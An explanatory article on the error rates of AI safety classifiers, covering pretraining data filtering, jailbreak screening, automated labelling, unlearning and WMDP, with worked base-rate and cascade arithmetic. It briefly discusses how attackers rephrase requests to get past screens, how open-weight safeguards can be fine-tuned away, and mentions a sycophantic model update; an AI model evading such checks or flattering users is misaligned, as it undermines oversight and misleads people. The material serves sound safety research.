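# Classifier errors in AI safety: training-data filters, output screening and automated labels

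## Where AI safety relies on classifiers, and how their errors are counted

A safety classifier is an automatic rule or model that marks text as hazardous or not. It can be anything from a list of forbidden words to a large language model that reads a whole conversation. AI developers use classifiers because there is too much text for people to read. A training corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, and a commercial chatbot constantly adds new text. A developer may delete flagged documents from the training data, refuse flagged exchanges with users, or use the classifier's output as labels for further training or grading, and the classifier's mistakes carry over into each of these uses.

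Where a classifier is used depends on how developers build a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as feeding the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. When the model makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside the network. This produces a base model that contains a broad range of information. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a much smaller, chosen dataset, to adapt it to a task or teach it to refuse certain requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the fine-tuning runs they later used to attack those models took about 305 million.

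### Three uses

Pretraining data filtering means removing flagged text from the corpus before training starts. EleutherAI, the research group that worked on the paper *Deep Ignorance*, explains the rationale in a blog post of the same name, which says that a model with no knowledge of bomb-making is of little help to a bomber even if it never refuses a request. In the paper, O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a language model to help draw up a list of 6,178 technical terms, then searched some 410 million web documents for those terms. They kept every document with fewer than two of the terms, so about 92% of the corpus needed only a text search. In one version of the filter, the remaining documents went to ModernBERT, a small language model the team had fine-tuned to score text for hazardous content, and the team dropped those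 that scored above a set value. Engineers call this two-step arrangement a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes only what it flags to a more accurate one. In a stricter version, the team skipped ModernBERT and dropped every document the list had flagged.

Commercial developers also filter their training data but publish less about it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions automated filtering of the pretraining corpus for harmful content, sexual material and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that none of the frontier developers who mentioned such filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

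Classifiers can also screen exchanges between a finished model and its users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system is mainly meant to counter jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. It checks the user's prompt together with the model's reply as the reply is generated. The first classifier needs very little extra compute because it reads the model's internal activations, numbers the network already computes while generating text. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that uses more compute, and the system refuses only if the second classifier flags the exchange. Written rules define what Claude may help with. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional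 classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, a class under strict international control. During a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000.

Automatic labelling is less visible because it doesn't remove text or show users a refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a classifier to score every document in a pretraining corpus from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and added written reflections only to documents above a threshold. Automated graders also label text. To grade attempts to break Anthropic's system, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a rubric for each forbidden question, and used further model calls to check how many of the rubric's criteria an answer met. They counted an answer as harmful if it reached at least half the score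 of a model without safeguards. If such a grader misses harmful answers, the system will seem more robust than it is.

### Counting the errors

All of these classifiers are screening tests, and medicine has standard terms for describing how such tests perform. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 documents, of which 100 are truly hazardous.

| | Truly hazardous | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
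| Flagged | 90 (hits) | 90 (false alarms) | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 (misses) | 810 (correct passes) | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly hazardous: 100/1,000, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of truly hazardous items that the classifier flags: 90/100, or 90%. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: 90/900, or 10%. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, here 90%.
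- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly hazardous: 90/180, or 50%. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.

Recall and the false positive rate each use a single column of the table, so adding more harmless documents of the same kind changes neither. Precision uses both columns and falls as hazards get rarer. For this reason, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) treats sensitivity and specificity as stable features of a test, and the predictive values as dependent on both the test and the population.

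Most classifiers output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. Monaghan and colleagues give a real example, a blood measurement used to screen for prostate cancer. Biopsies had found significant cancer in 499 of 2,162 men. With the threshold at 0.08, the test flagged 489 of those 499, a recall of 98%, but it also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without significant cancer, a false positive rate of 84%. Raising the threshold to 0.15 lowered the false positive rate to 43% and recall to 72%. At 0.05, recall rose to 99.6%, but the test flagged 97% of the men without significant cancer. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better test.

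A text filter's threshold can be adjusted in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues set ModernBERT's threshold at 0.0105, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the filter removed about 5% of the documents meant for the final part of pretraining. With the threshold at 0.5, it removed 2%.

Where to put the threshold depends on which kind of error does more harm. For one of their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues first set the tolerable refusal rate at 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and accepted whatever recall resulted. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores the opposite priority for pretraining data, with a threshold that gives extremely high recall at low precision. The difference makes sense because a paying customer notices a wrongful refusal at once, whereas many harmless pages, though not an unlimited number,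 can be removed from a corpus without much harm.

Papers often report only F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. The formula treats the two rates alike, so F1 doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 58% and a recall of 98% on one test set, for an F1 of 73. If the two rates were swapped, F1 would still be 73, but the filter would let through 42% of the hazardous documents instead of 2%. On another test set, with ordinary web pages added, recall stayed at 98% but F1 dropped to 61 because the filter raised more false alarms.

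Filling in the table requires knowing which column each item belongs in. In the prostate study, the biopsy determined this. Doctors used to call such a test the gold standard, and *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* attributes the shift to "reference standard" to doubts about whether the test is always right. For text, the reference standard is a set of labels from experts or, increasingly, from another language model.

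Precision is also much easier to check than recall, because it requires reviewing only the flagged documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reviewed 975 documents that its classifier had scored as severe, confirming 2.7% as severe and finding 61% benign, including domain-registration records, source code and chemical safety sheets. But the audit sampled only documents with a score of 3 or more, so it could not reveal what the classifier had missed among those with lower scores. A milder version of this problem affects the 98% recall in *Deep Ignorance*. The web pages in the larger test set all came from pages that the keyword list had already flagged, so none of them could count as a miss. The recall figure is therefore based on scientific papers and machine-generated rewrites of those papers as lectures, exams and articles.

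### Open weights, unlearning and WMDP

A developer who keeps a model's weights closed offers it only through their own service, where they can filter traffic, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Anyone can download open weights, and open models lag the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that users of an open model can switch off any filter outside the model and fine-tune safeguards away, and that nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o when an April 2025 update proved excessively sycophantic, but it could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had released. Developers of open models therefore have to use classifiers before release.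 Researchers measure tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to give the model the knowledge that its developer withheld or suppressed.

Filtering is no help once a model has already trained on the text. Unlearning is the remedy for that case: it changes the trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge. The usual baseline is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, first presented under the name CUT. The method needs a "forget" set of texts from the domain to suppress and a "retain" set of ordinary text, and it fine-tunes the model to minimise a loss with two terms:

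$$L = \lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{forget}}) - t \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \lVert M_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{retain}}) - M_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ stands for the activations at one chosen layer, before and after the change, and $t$ is a target that deliberately differs from the original activations. The forget term disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, the retain term preserves its processing of ordinary text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. In CUT, Li and colleagues derived the direction in which to shift the activations by comparing those for "You are a novice at" some hazardous skill with those for "You are an expert at" it. Training alters only a few layers, so *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as a controlled perturbation within a small window of the network. Unlearning still requires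 classification, since somebody has to decide what goes into the forget set. Li and colleagues warn that using a badly specified forget set deletes too little or too much.

To test whether the knowledge is gone, researchers mostly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark from the same paper. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), and 1,273 of them make up the biology part, WMDP-Bio. Each question has four answer options, so random guessing scores 25%. CUT lowered the WMDP-Bio score of one model, Zephyr-7B, from 65.5% to 29.3%, which is not far above guessing.

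The benchmark tests for dangerous knowledge indirectly, because a public exam on building weapons would itself help someone build them. Li and colleagues instead asked about knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous knowledge, and they removed any questions their experts considered sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions private as a check. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for the sensitive ones. A model that scores poorly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is harder to interpret because the model may still be unable to put the facts together.

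O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and that three language models given only the answer choices, without the questions, scored between 50% and 55%. They set aside the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly and used the other 868 as a harder version. On the full set, a model can therefore score well above chance (25%) through skill at taking tests.

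### Can a measure beat its classifier?

All these uses raise the question of how much better a safety measure can be than the classifier it depends on. If a corpus contains 100,000 hazardous documents, a filter with 98% recall leaves 2,000 of them in, and no formula in the section above gives their effect on the model. If a model has to see a fact many times to learn it, 2,000 scattered documents may teach it almost nothing. But perhaps the classifier misses a single subfield and the 2,000 documents all belong to it, in which case the model learns that subfield as well as it would have without a filter. Misses matter differently on a deployed model, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version gets through.

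Researchers have only begun to separate these possibilities experimentally. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with a training signal that works against the knowledge a developer wants the model to lack, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. It notes that documents the filter misses remain available for ordinary pretraining, but its experiments did not systematically vary the quality of the classifier. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter was inadequate, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

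## What error rates imply when hazards are rare

Suppose a filter has 98% recall and an 8% false positive rate. These rates alone don't show how much of the deleted text was hazardous or how much hazardous text the filter left in, because both also depend on the prevalence of hazardous text. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines the three numbers. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the formula for medical tests, and the same steps work for documents.

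### From recall to precision

Let $N$ be the number of documents, $\pi$ the prevalence, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate. The corpus contains $N\pi$ hazardous documents, of which the filter flags $N\pi r$. It also contains $N(1-\pi)$ harmless ones, of which the filter flags $N(1-\pi)f$. Precision is the hazardous part of everything flagged, and $N$ cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

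The misses are the hazardous documents that the filter did not flag:

$$\text{misses} = N\pi(1-r)$$

Here $N$ stays, so the same filter misses twice as many documents in a corpus twice the size.

The table shows a hypothetical filter with 98% recall and an 8% false positive rate, applied to 400 million documents at two invented prevalences. The filter's rates resemble those of the stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which had 98% recall on its test set and flagged about 8% of the corpus.

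| | 0.1% hazardous | 0.01% hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| Hazardous documents removed | 392,000 | 39,200 |
| Hazardous documents missed | 8,000 | 800 |
| Harmless documents removed | about 32 million | about 32 million |
| Precision | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Hazardous share of what remains | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 460,000 |

When hazards become ten times rarer, precision falls to about a tenth of its earlier value, because the filter removes as many harmless documents as before but fewer hazardous ones. Recall stays at 98%. In both columns, the filter makes hazardous documents about 46 times rarer ($(1-f)/(1-r) = 0.92/0.02$).

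A precision of 1.2% would be intolerable if a person had to act on each flag, but a developer who only deletes the flagged documents loses 8% of the corpus, which may be acceptable. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would keep 28 million more harmless documents but leave the same 8,000 hazardous ones in place. The absolute number of misses therefore limits what removal can achieve, and only higher recall or a smaller corpus reduces that number.

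Precision can also be expressed as the odds that a flagged document is hazardous, which equal the odds before screening multiplied by $r/f$, here 12.25. Two classifiers that screen the same corpus start from the same odds, so the one with the larger ratio has the higher precision at any prevalence. When *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for spotting invented references in papers, varied the share of invented references from 1% to 5%, the ranking of the tools by precision hardly changed. But at 2%, the best independent tool reached a precision of only about 16%. A test set with an unrealistic prevalence can thus show which of two classifiers is more precise and still give a badly wrong estimate of each one's precision in use.

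The calculation assumes that recall stays fixed as prevalence changes. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* points out that this holds only if disease status is the sole influence on the test result. Severity can also affect the result. For example, an exercise test for heart disease performs differently in patients with severe and mild disease. Similarly, if someone has already removed the blatant hazards from a corpus, prevalence will be low, but the remaining hazards will be hard to detect, so a filter that had 98% recall on the original corpus will probably have lower recall on this one.

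### Base rates in medicine and security

Doctors faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decision-making* (1995) warned that published figures for a test's accuracy and predictive values can mislead, because most diseases are less common among ordinary patients than in study populations. It proposed standardising the published figures to account for prevalence. Psychologists call overlooking prevalence the base-rate fallacy, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites Bar-Hillel's 1980 work on it.

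Axelsson (1999) brought the argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates the fallacy with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

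Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so about 20 records in a million are part of an intrusion. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson wrote that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Reducing the detection rate from 100% to 70% matters much less. At the lower false positive rate, it reduces the share of alarms that are real from 66% to 58%.

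Axelsson concluded from this that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance. The conclusion depends on who receives the alarms. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties, who would stop paying attention if half the alarms were false, and noted that studies of plant operators suggested people tolerate even fewer. The same limit applies to any AI safety measure that sends flags to human reviewers or refuses paying users. Anthropic's system refuses only 0.05% of harmless queries. But if one query in 100,000 is hazardous and the system catches 90% of those, then out of ten million queries it would stop 90 hazardous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, a precision under 2%. The limit doesn't apply to a pretraining filter that removes documents without human review.

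Axelsson also calculated the chance that a record is innocent if the detector raises no alarm. It is close to 100% whatever the detection rate, because almost every record is innocent. For the same reason, a high percentage of harmless documents in filtered data is weak evidence that the filter works. In the 400-million-document example, 99.998% of the documents left after filtering are harmless, but so were 99.9% of the original documents.

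Security screening of people gives the same result. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a lie detector more accurate than the evidence supports. With a sensitive threshold, eight spies fail the test along with 1,598 loyal employees. With a less sensitive one, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. If 5,000 of the 10,000 were guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council found that the base rate affected the number of false alarms per spy caught far more than the test's accuracy or threshold did.

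### What "96% accurate" leaves out

With the stricter threshold, the hypothetical lie detector classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but clears eight out of ten spies. Declaring everyone loyal would be correct for 99.9% of employees. Accuracy, the share of all items that a test gets right, mostly reflects how the test performs on the larger group. It equals $\pi r + (1-\pi)(1-f)$, and when $\pi$ is tiny the first term is close to zero.

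Such a figure is hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to build a classifier that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from benign ones about energy, medicine or policy, and announced that it was 96% accurate in preliminary testing. More usefully, the announcement also reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful test prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. With $f = 0$, the formula for accuracy reduces to $1 - 0.052\pi$. Setting this equal to 0.962 shows that about 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful, whereas the share in real traffic is surely minute.

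At a prevalence of one in 10,000, a classifier with the same recall and still no false alarms would have an accuracy of 99.9995%. One that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. The headline figure of 96% therefore depends as much on the mix of prompts in the test as on the classifier.

The test was also too small for zero false positives to rule out a substantial error rate. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, it used more than 300 synthetic prompts, which would put the number of benign ones at roughly 80. A classifier with a true false positive rate of 3.7% would still raise no false alarms on 80 benign prompts about one time in twenty. If the rate were that high and one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 400 would be right. The test is therefore compatible with a precision anywhere from under 1% to 100%. Once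 it was running on real conversations, the classifier did raise false alarms when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that these were identified as harmless in a further step, which reviewed several flagged conversations together.

The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally stated that the tool had labelled 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful. An editor's note corrected this to 5.2% of harmful conversations labelled as benign. In a million conversations with 100 harmful ones, the corrected rate means about five misses, while the original would have meant about 52,000 false alarms.

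Benchmarks with equal numbers of good and bad cases also make F1 misleading. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can predict from an AI agent's early steps that the agent will do something unethical. It pairs each unethical sequence with an ethical one. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small general model, had an F1 of 0.667 in all five subject areas, the same as a monitor would get by flagging everything. It beat Qwen3Guard-8B, a model trained for safety screening, which averaged 0.222. If one sequence in 1,000 were unethical, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.002.

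A developer who chooses a classifier by overall accuracy may pick the one that misses far more hazards at the low false-positive rate a deployed system needs. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared classifiers that reason in writing before they answer with classifiers that answer directly. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, it lowered one fine-tuned safety classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%.

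### Combining two classifiers

Medicine usually deals with a screening test's low precision by giving a better test to those who test positive. The National Research Council noted that the lie detector had no such follow-up. For text, a second classifier can provide one by checking what the first flagged, as in the cascades already described. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes two simple ways to combine a pair of tests. The AND rule counts an item as positive only if both tests flag it, while the OR rule counts it as positive if either does.

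A cascade follows the AND rule, since the second classifier receives only the documents that the first one flags. Suppose the two classifiers have recalls of 98% and 95% and miss hazardous documents independently. The cascade's recall is then 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%. Under the OR rule, a hazardous document goes unflagged only if both classifiers miss it, which happens to 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, of hazardous documents.

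The next table shows the results of both rules on the illustrative corpus with 400,000 hazardous documents. The figures are based on each classifier flagging 8% of harmless documents, independently of the other.

| | Recall | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 98% | 8,000 | 32 million |
| Both must flag | 93.1% | 27,600 | 2.6 million |
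| Either may flag, independent misses | 99.9% | 400 | 61 million |
| Either may flag, shared blind spot | 99.0% | about 4,200 | 61 million |

The last row shows what happens if 1% of the hazardous documents are of a kind that neither classifier recognises, perhaps because they are in a language missing from the training data of both. The individual recalls are still 98% and 95%, and misses among the other hazardous documents are still independent, yet ten times as many hazardous documents survive as in the row above. In the worst case, such as running the same keyword list twice, the second classifier misses everything that the first one misses, and the OR rule leaves all 8,000 in place.

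The AND rule is much less sensitive to this assumption. With these two classifiers, its recall must lie between 93% and 95%, however their misses overlap. A developer can also avoid the assumption by measuring the second classifier's recall only on hazardous documents that the first has flagged. Multiplying the two recalls then gives the AND rule's exact recall.

Fanshawe and colleagues give a real example of shared misses, from 1,309 patients with symptoms who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found nine of the ten cancers. If the tests had missed cancers independently, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive would have had an expected recall of 99%. Recall stayed at 90% because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. Ten cancers are too few to settle the size of the effect (the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 60%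 to 98%). False alarms also tended to recur in the same people, and this result rests on many more patients. Of the patients without cancer, 86.4% tested negative both times, compared with the 81.1% that would be expected if false alarms were independent.

Two different language models are only partly independent tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This is indirect evidence about hazard classifiers, which have only two possible answers. Two such classifiers always agree when both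 are wrong about a document, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same document.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured exactly that, though on a different task. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effectively independent votes:

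$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is their average correlation. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise the total above $1/\bar{\phi}$, about 2.6. Differences in item difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. If the misses of the two illustrative filters had a correlation of 0.391, the OR rule would leave about 5,200 hazardous documents in the corpus instead of 400.

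*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models judging which answer people prefer shared errors across several datasets, and reports that higher accuracy does not necessarily make errors more independent. Combining classifiers that use different inputs seems more promising than using more accurate ones. Cunningham and colleagues combined a classifier of the exchange's text with a probe of the model's internal activations. The classifier's and probe's scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, and averaging them stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers did, even though all were trained on the same distribution of data.

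### Where the medical analogy fails

Unlike tumours, intruders can study the systems meant to detect them. Axelsson expected the more skilled intruders to vary their techniques, since the makers of a commercial system could not keep its detection rules secret. In a large US military-funded evaluation that Axelsson discussed, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. The National Research Council likewise worried that trained spies could defeat a lie detector. For a classifier that screens a chatbot's users, recall on past attacks may therefore be a poor guide to recall on future ones. Old web pages don't change to evade a filter, so the medical arithmetic suits pretraining data better, provided the developer has sampled the unflagged documents well enough to know the recall.

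Cancer screening and training-data filtering also differ in how misses cause harm. Each missed cancer harms a particular patient, so halving the misses roughly halves the harm. A missed document does harm only through what a model learns from it combined with the rest of the corpus. Yet the formula for misses counts a rare protocol the same as a fact found in any textbook.

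## Producing labels and checking them

The calculations so far assume we know whether each document is hazardous. In practice, somebody has to write down what counts as hazardous and then find or make examples. A classifier trained on those examples can learn any mistakes in them, and a test that uses the same examples won't reveal those mistakes.

### Deciding what counts

Defining a category involves many choices, even when the subject is harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford wanted a model that knew biology but not medicine. They based their definition of "medical" mostly on the topics in the three sets of exam questions they later used to test the model. Human physiology, virology, neurology and medical devices count as medical, while psychiatry, epidemiology, pregnancy and cosmetic surgery don't. A classifier that lets through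 a page on how epidemics spread is therefore correct by this definition, although many doctors would call the page medical. A developer worried about biological weapons has to make similar choices about virology, and every error rate they report will depend on those choices.

Such a definition picks out text about a subject, but the developer wants to remove text that makes a model better at it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text improves a model's medical ability without containing any medical knowledge. They use a text's subject as a proxy for its effect on the model, which is much harder to measure.

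The developer must also choose how much text gets a single label. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but according to their separate token labels, only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, including many that the classifier did not flag.

### Where labels come from

Collecting labels from experts takes a long time because experts work slowly and hazardous documents are rare. If one document in 1,000 is hazardous, an expert who reads documents at random needs to read about 100,000 to find 100 hazardous ones, which takes nearly 1,700 hours at a minute each. Experts can save most of this time by reading only documents that a keyword list has flagged, but then the labelled set contains no hazards that the list missed.

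A language model can label far more documents than people can. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 apply their definition to 128,000 documents, answering only yes or no, and trained their document classifier on the answers. But a model that misjudges one document will probably misjudge others of the same kind, so labelling more documents doesn't average the error away.

A labeller's biases can also change when its developer releases a new version. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Model judges' preference for their own writing had strengthened, while their preference for longer answers had weakened. Anyone who switches to a newer model for labelling should therefore measure error rates again.

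Developers can generate synthetic documents instead of searching for rare hazardous ones. A developer asks a language model to write some hazardous documents and some harmless ones, and labels each one according to its prompt. If the model follows its instructions, nearly all the labels will be right. But a model's tidy answer to a question about pathogens may have little in common with a forum thread or a badly scanned thesis, and a classifier has to recognise hazardous material in those too.

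Labels for single tokens are harder to obtain, because experts seldom mark up text word by word. Rathi and Radford derived theirs from a language model's internal activations, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features respond to a recognisable theme. The autoencoder they used had about 16,000 features and was already available for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. They labelled tokens in three steps:

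1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which descriptions were medical. Rathi and Radford discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at least four standard deviations above the average.
3. They then labelled a neighbouring token as medical if any of the 600 features responded to it at all, and repeated this step until no more labels changed.

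The second step requires two features because a broad one, such as "references to health and medical information", may also respond to biochemistry. The third step is meant to capture all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". Rathi and Radford chose the cut-offs mostly by inspecting the results, and they describe the labels as noisy in systematic ways.

Running a model of this size over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of its tokens. On web documents, this classifier reached an F1 of 0.894, while the document classifier reached 0.941. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels and the second measures agreement with Claude's, and a doctor might disagree with both sets of labels.

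### How label errors limit a classifier

Suppose a labeller finds 90% of the hazardous documents in a test set and never marks a harmless one as hazardous. A classifier then flags 98% of the documents the labeller marked and no others. Its measured recall is 98%, but its true recall is 0.90 × 0.98, or about 88%. The hazardous documents that the labeller missed are labelled harmless, so if a better classifier flagged one, that would count as a false alarm.

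The phrase "and nothing else" describes the worst case. More generally, let $\ell$ be the labeller's recall, $c_1$ the share of the labeller's hits that the classifier flags, and $c_0$ the share of the labeller's misses that it flags:

$$\text{true recall} = \ell c_1 + (1-\ell)c_0$$

With $\ell = 0.90$ and $c_1 = 0.98$, true recall is 88% if $c_0$ is zero and 93% if $c_0$ is one half. If the labeller's misses are random, the classifier may catch 98% of them too, which would make the reported figure correct. The worst case, $c_0 = 0$, becomes likely when the misses share a feature such as a language or a subfield, because a classifier trained on the same labels has been trained to mark such text as harmless.

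Rathi and Radford tested whether a classifier can improve on the labels it learns from. They trained a deliberately weak classifier on a small language model, used it to label new text, and then used those labels to train a second classifier on a much larger model. The second classifier was more accurate than the first when the labels applied to tokens, but consistently worse when they applied to whole documents. This difference may be partly due to the number of examples, since the same documents provide millions of token labels but at most 128,000 document labels.

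Rathi and Radford also found that a token classifier can learn from coarse labels. They had Claude label whole sentences or whole documents, gave each token the label of its sentence or document, and trained classifiers on the result. These classifiers agreed with the autoencoder's token labels only slightly less often than classifiers trained on the token labels themselves. They were also only marginally worse as filters, although the difference grew with the size of the model trained on the filtered text. A developer without a suitable autoencoder could therefore still build a token filter. Both results concern medicine, where Claude is a far better judge than the models Rathi and Radford were training. They warn that as models grow, it will be harder to find a labeler so much better than the model being trained.

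A labeller's false alarms can distort a test even more than its misses. In a million random documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous, a labeller with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would mark 950 hazardous documents and 9,990 harmless ones. A perfect classifier would flag only 950 of these 10,940 documents, so its recall measured against these labels would be 8.7%.

### Anthropic's test on synthetic documents

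Errors of this kind are rare in a synthetic test set, but Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows that using such a test set can still lead to choosing the wrong classifier. The researchers wanted to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. For the harmless documents, the model answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models. For the harmful ones, a version of the model without refusal training answered questions from WMDP.

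Chen and colleagues tested six classifiers on these documents:

- a small language model that they had fine-tuned on labelled examples;
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about harmful content, in two versions with different rules;
- two "holdout loss" classifiers, which flag a document if a model specialised in weapons text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does (they specialised one model by fine-tuning and the other by putting examples in its prompt);
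- FastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at pairs of adjacent words and ignores the wider context.

They also compiled a list of names associated with such weapons, but didn't score it because it covers only some of the harms.

The best prompted classifier had an F1 of 0.96, and the fine-tuned one came second with 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier. They tried the fine-tuned classifier alone, with the list of names flagging documents in parallel, and with the prompted classifier as a second step. They then pretrained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text, drawing the filtered set from a larger pool to keep the number of training examples equal.

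Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. Adding the prompted classifier, which had done best in the test, made the filter useless, and the model's score on WMDP was slightly higher than with no filtering. If the second step could only clear documents that the first had flagged, as in a cascade, that would explain why the filter removed too little. It wouldn't explain why the score was higher than the unfiltered model's, but that difference may be noise.

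Chen and colleagues suggest that the synthetic documents differed from real pretraining documents (a distribution shift). They add that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn from examples. The test may also have favoured the prompted classifier, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the documents and classified them. The team checked by hand a sample of the real documents flagged as harmful and found that they matched what the team wanted to remove, which is evidence of good precision but not of good recall.

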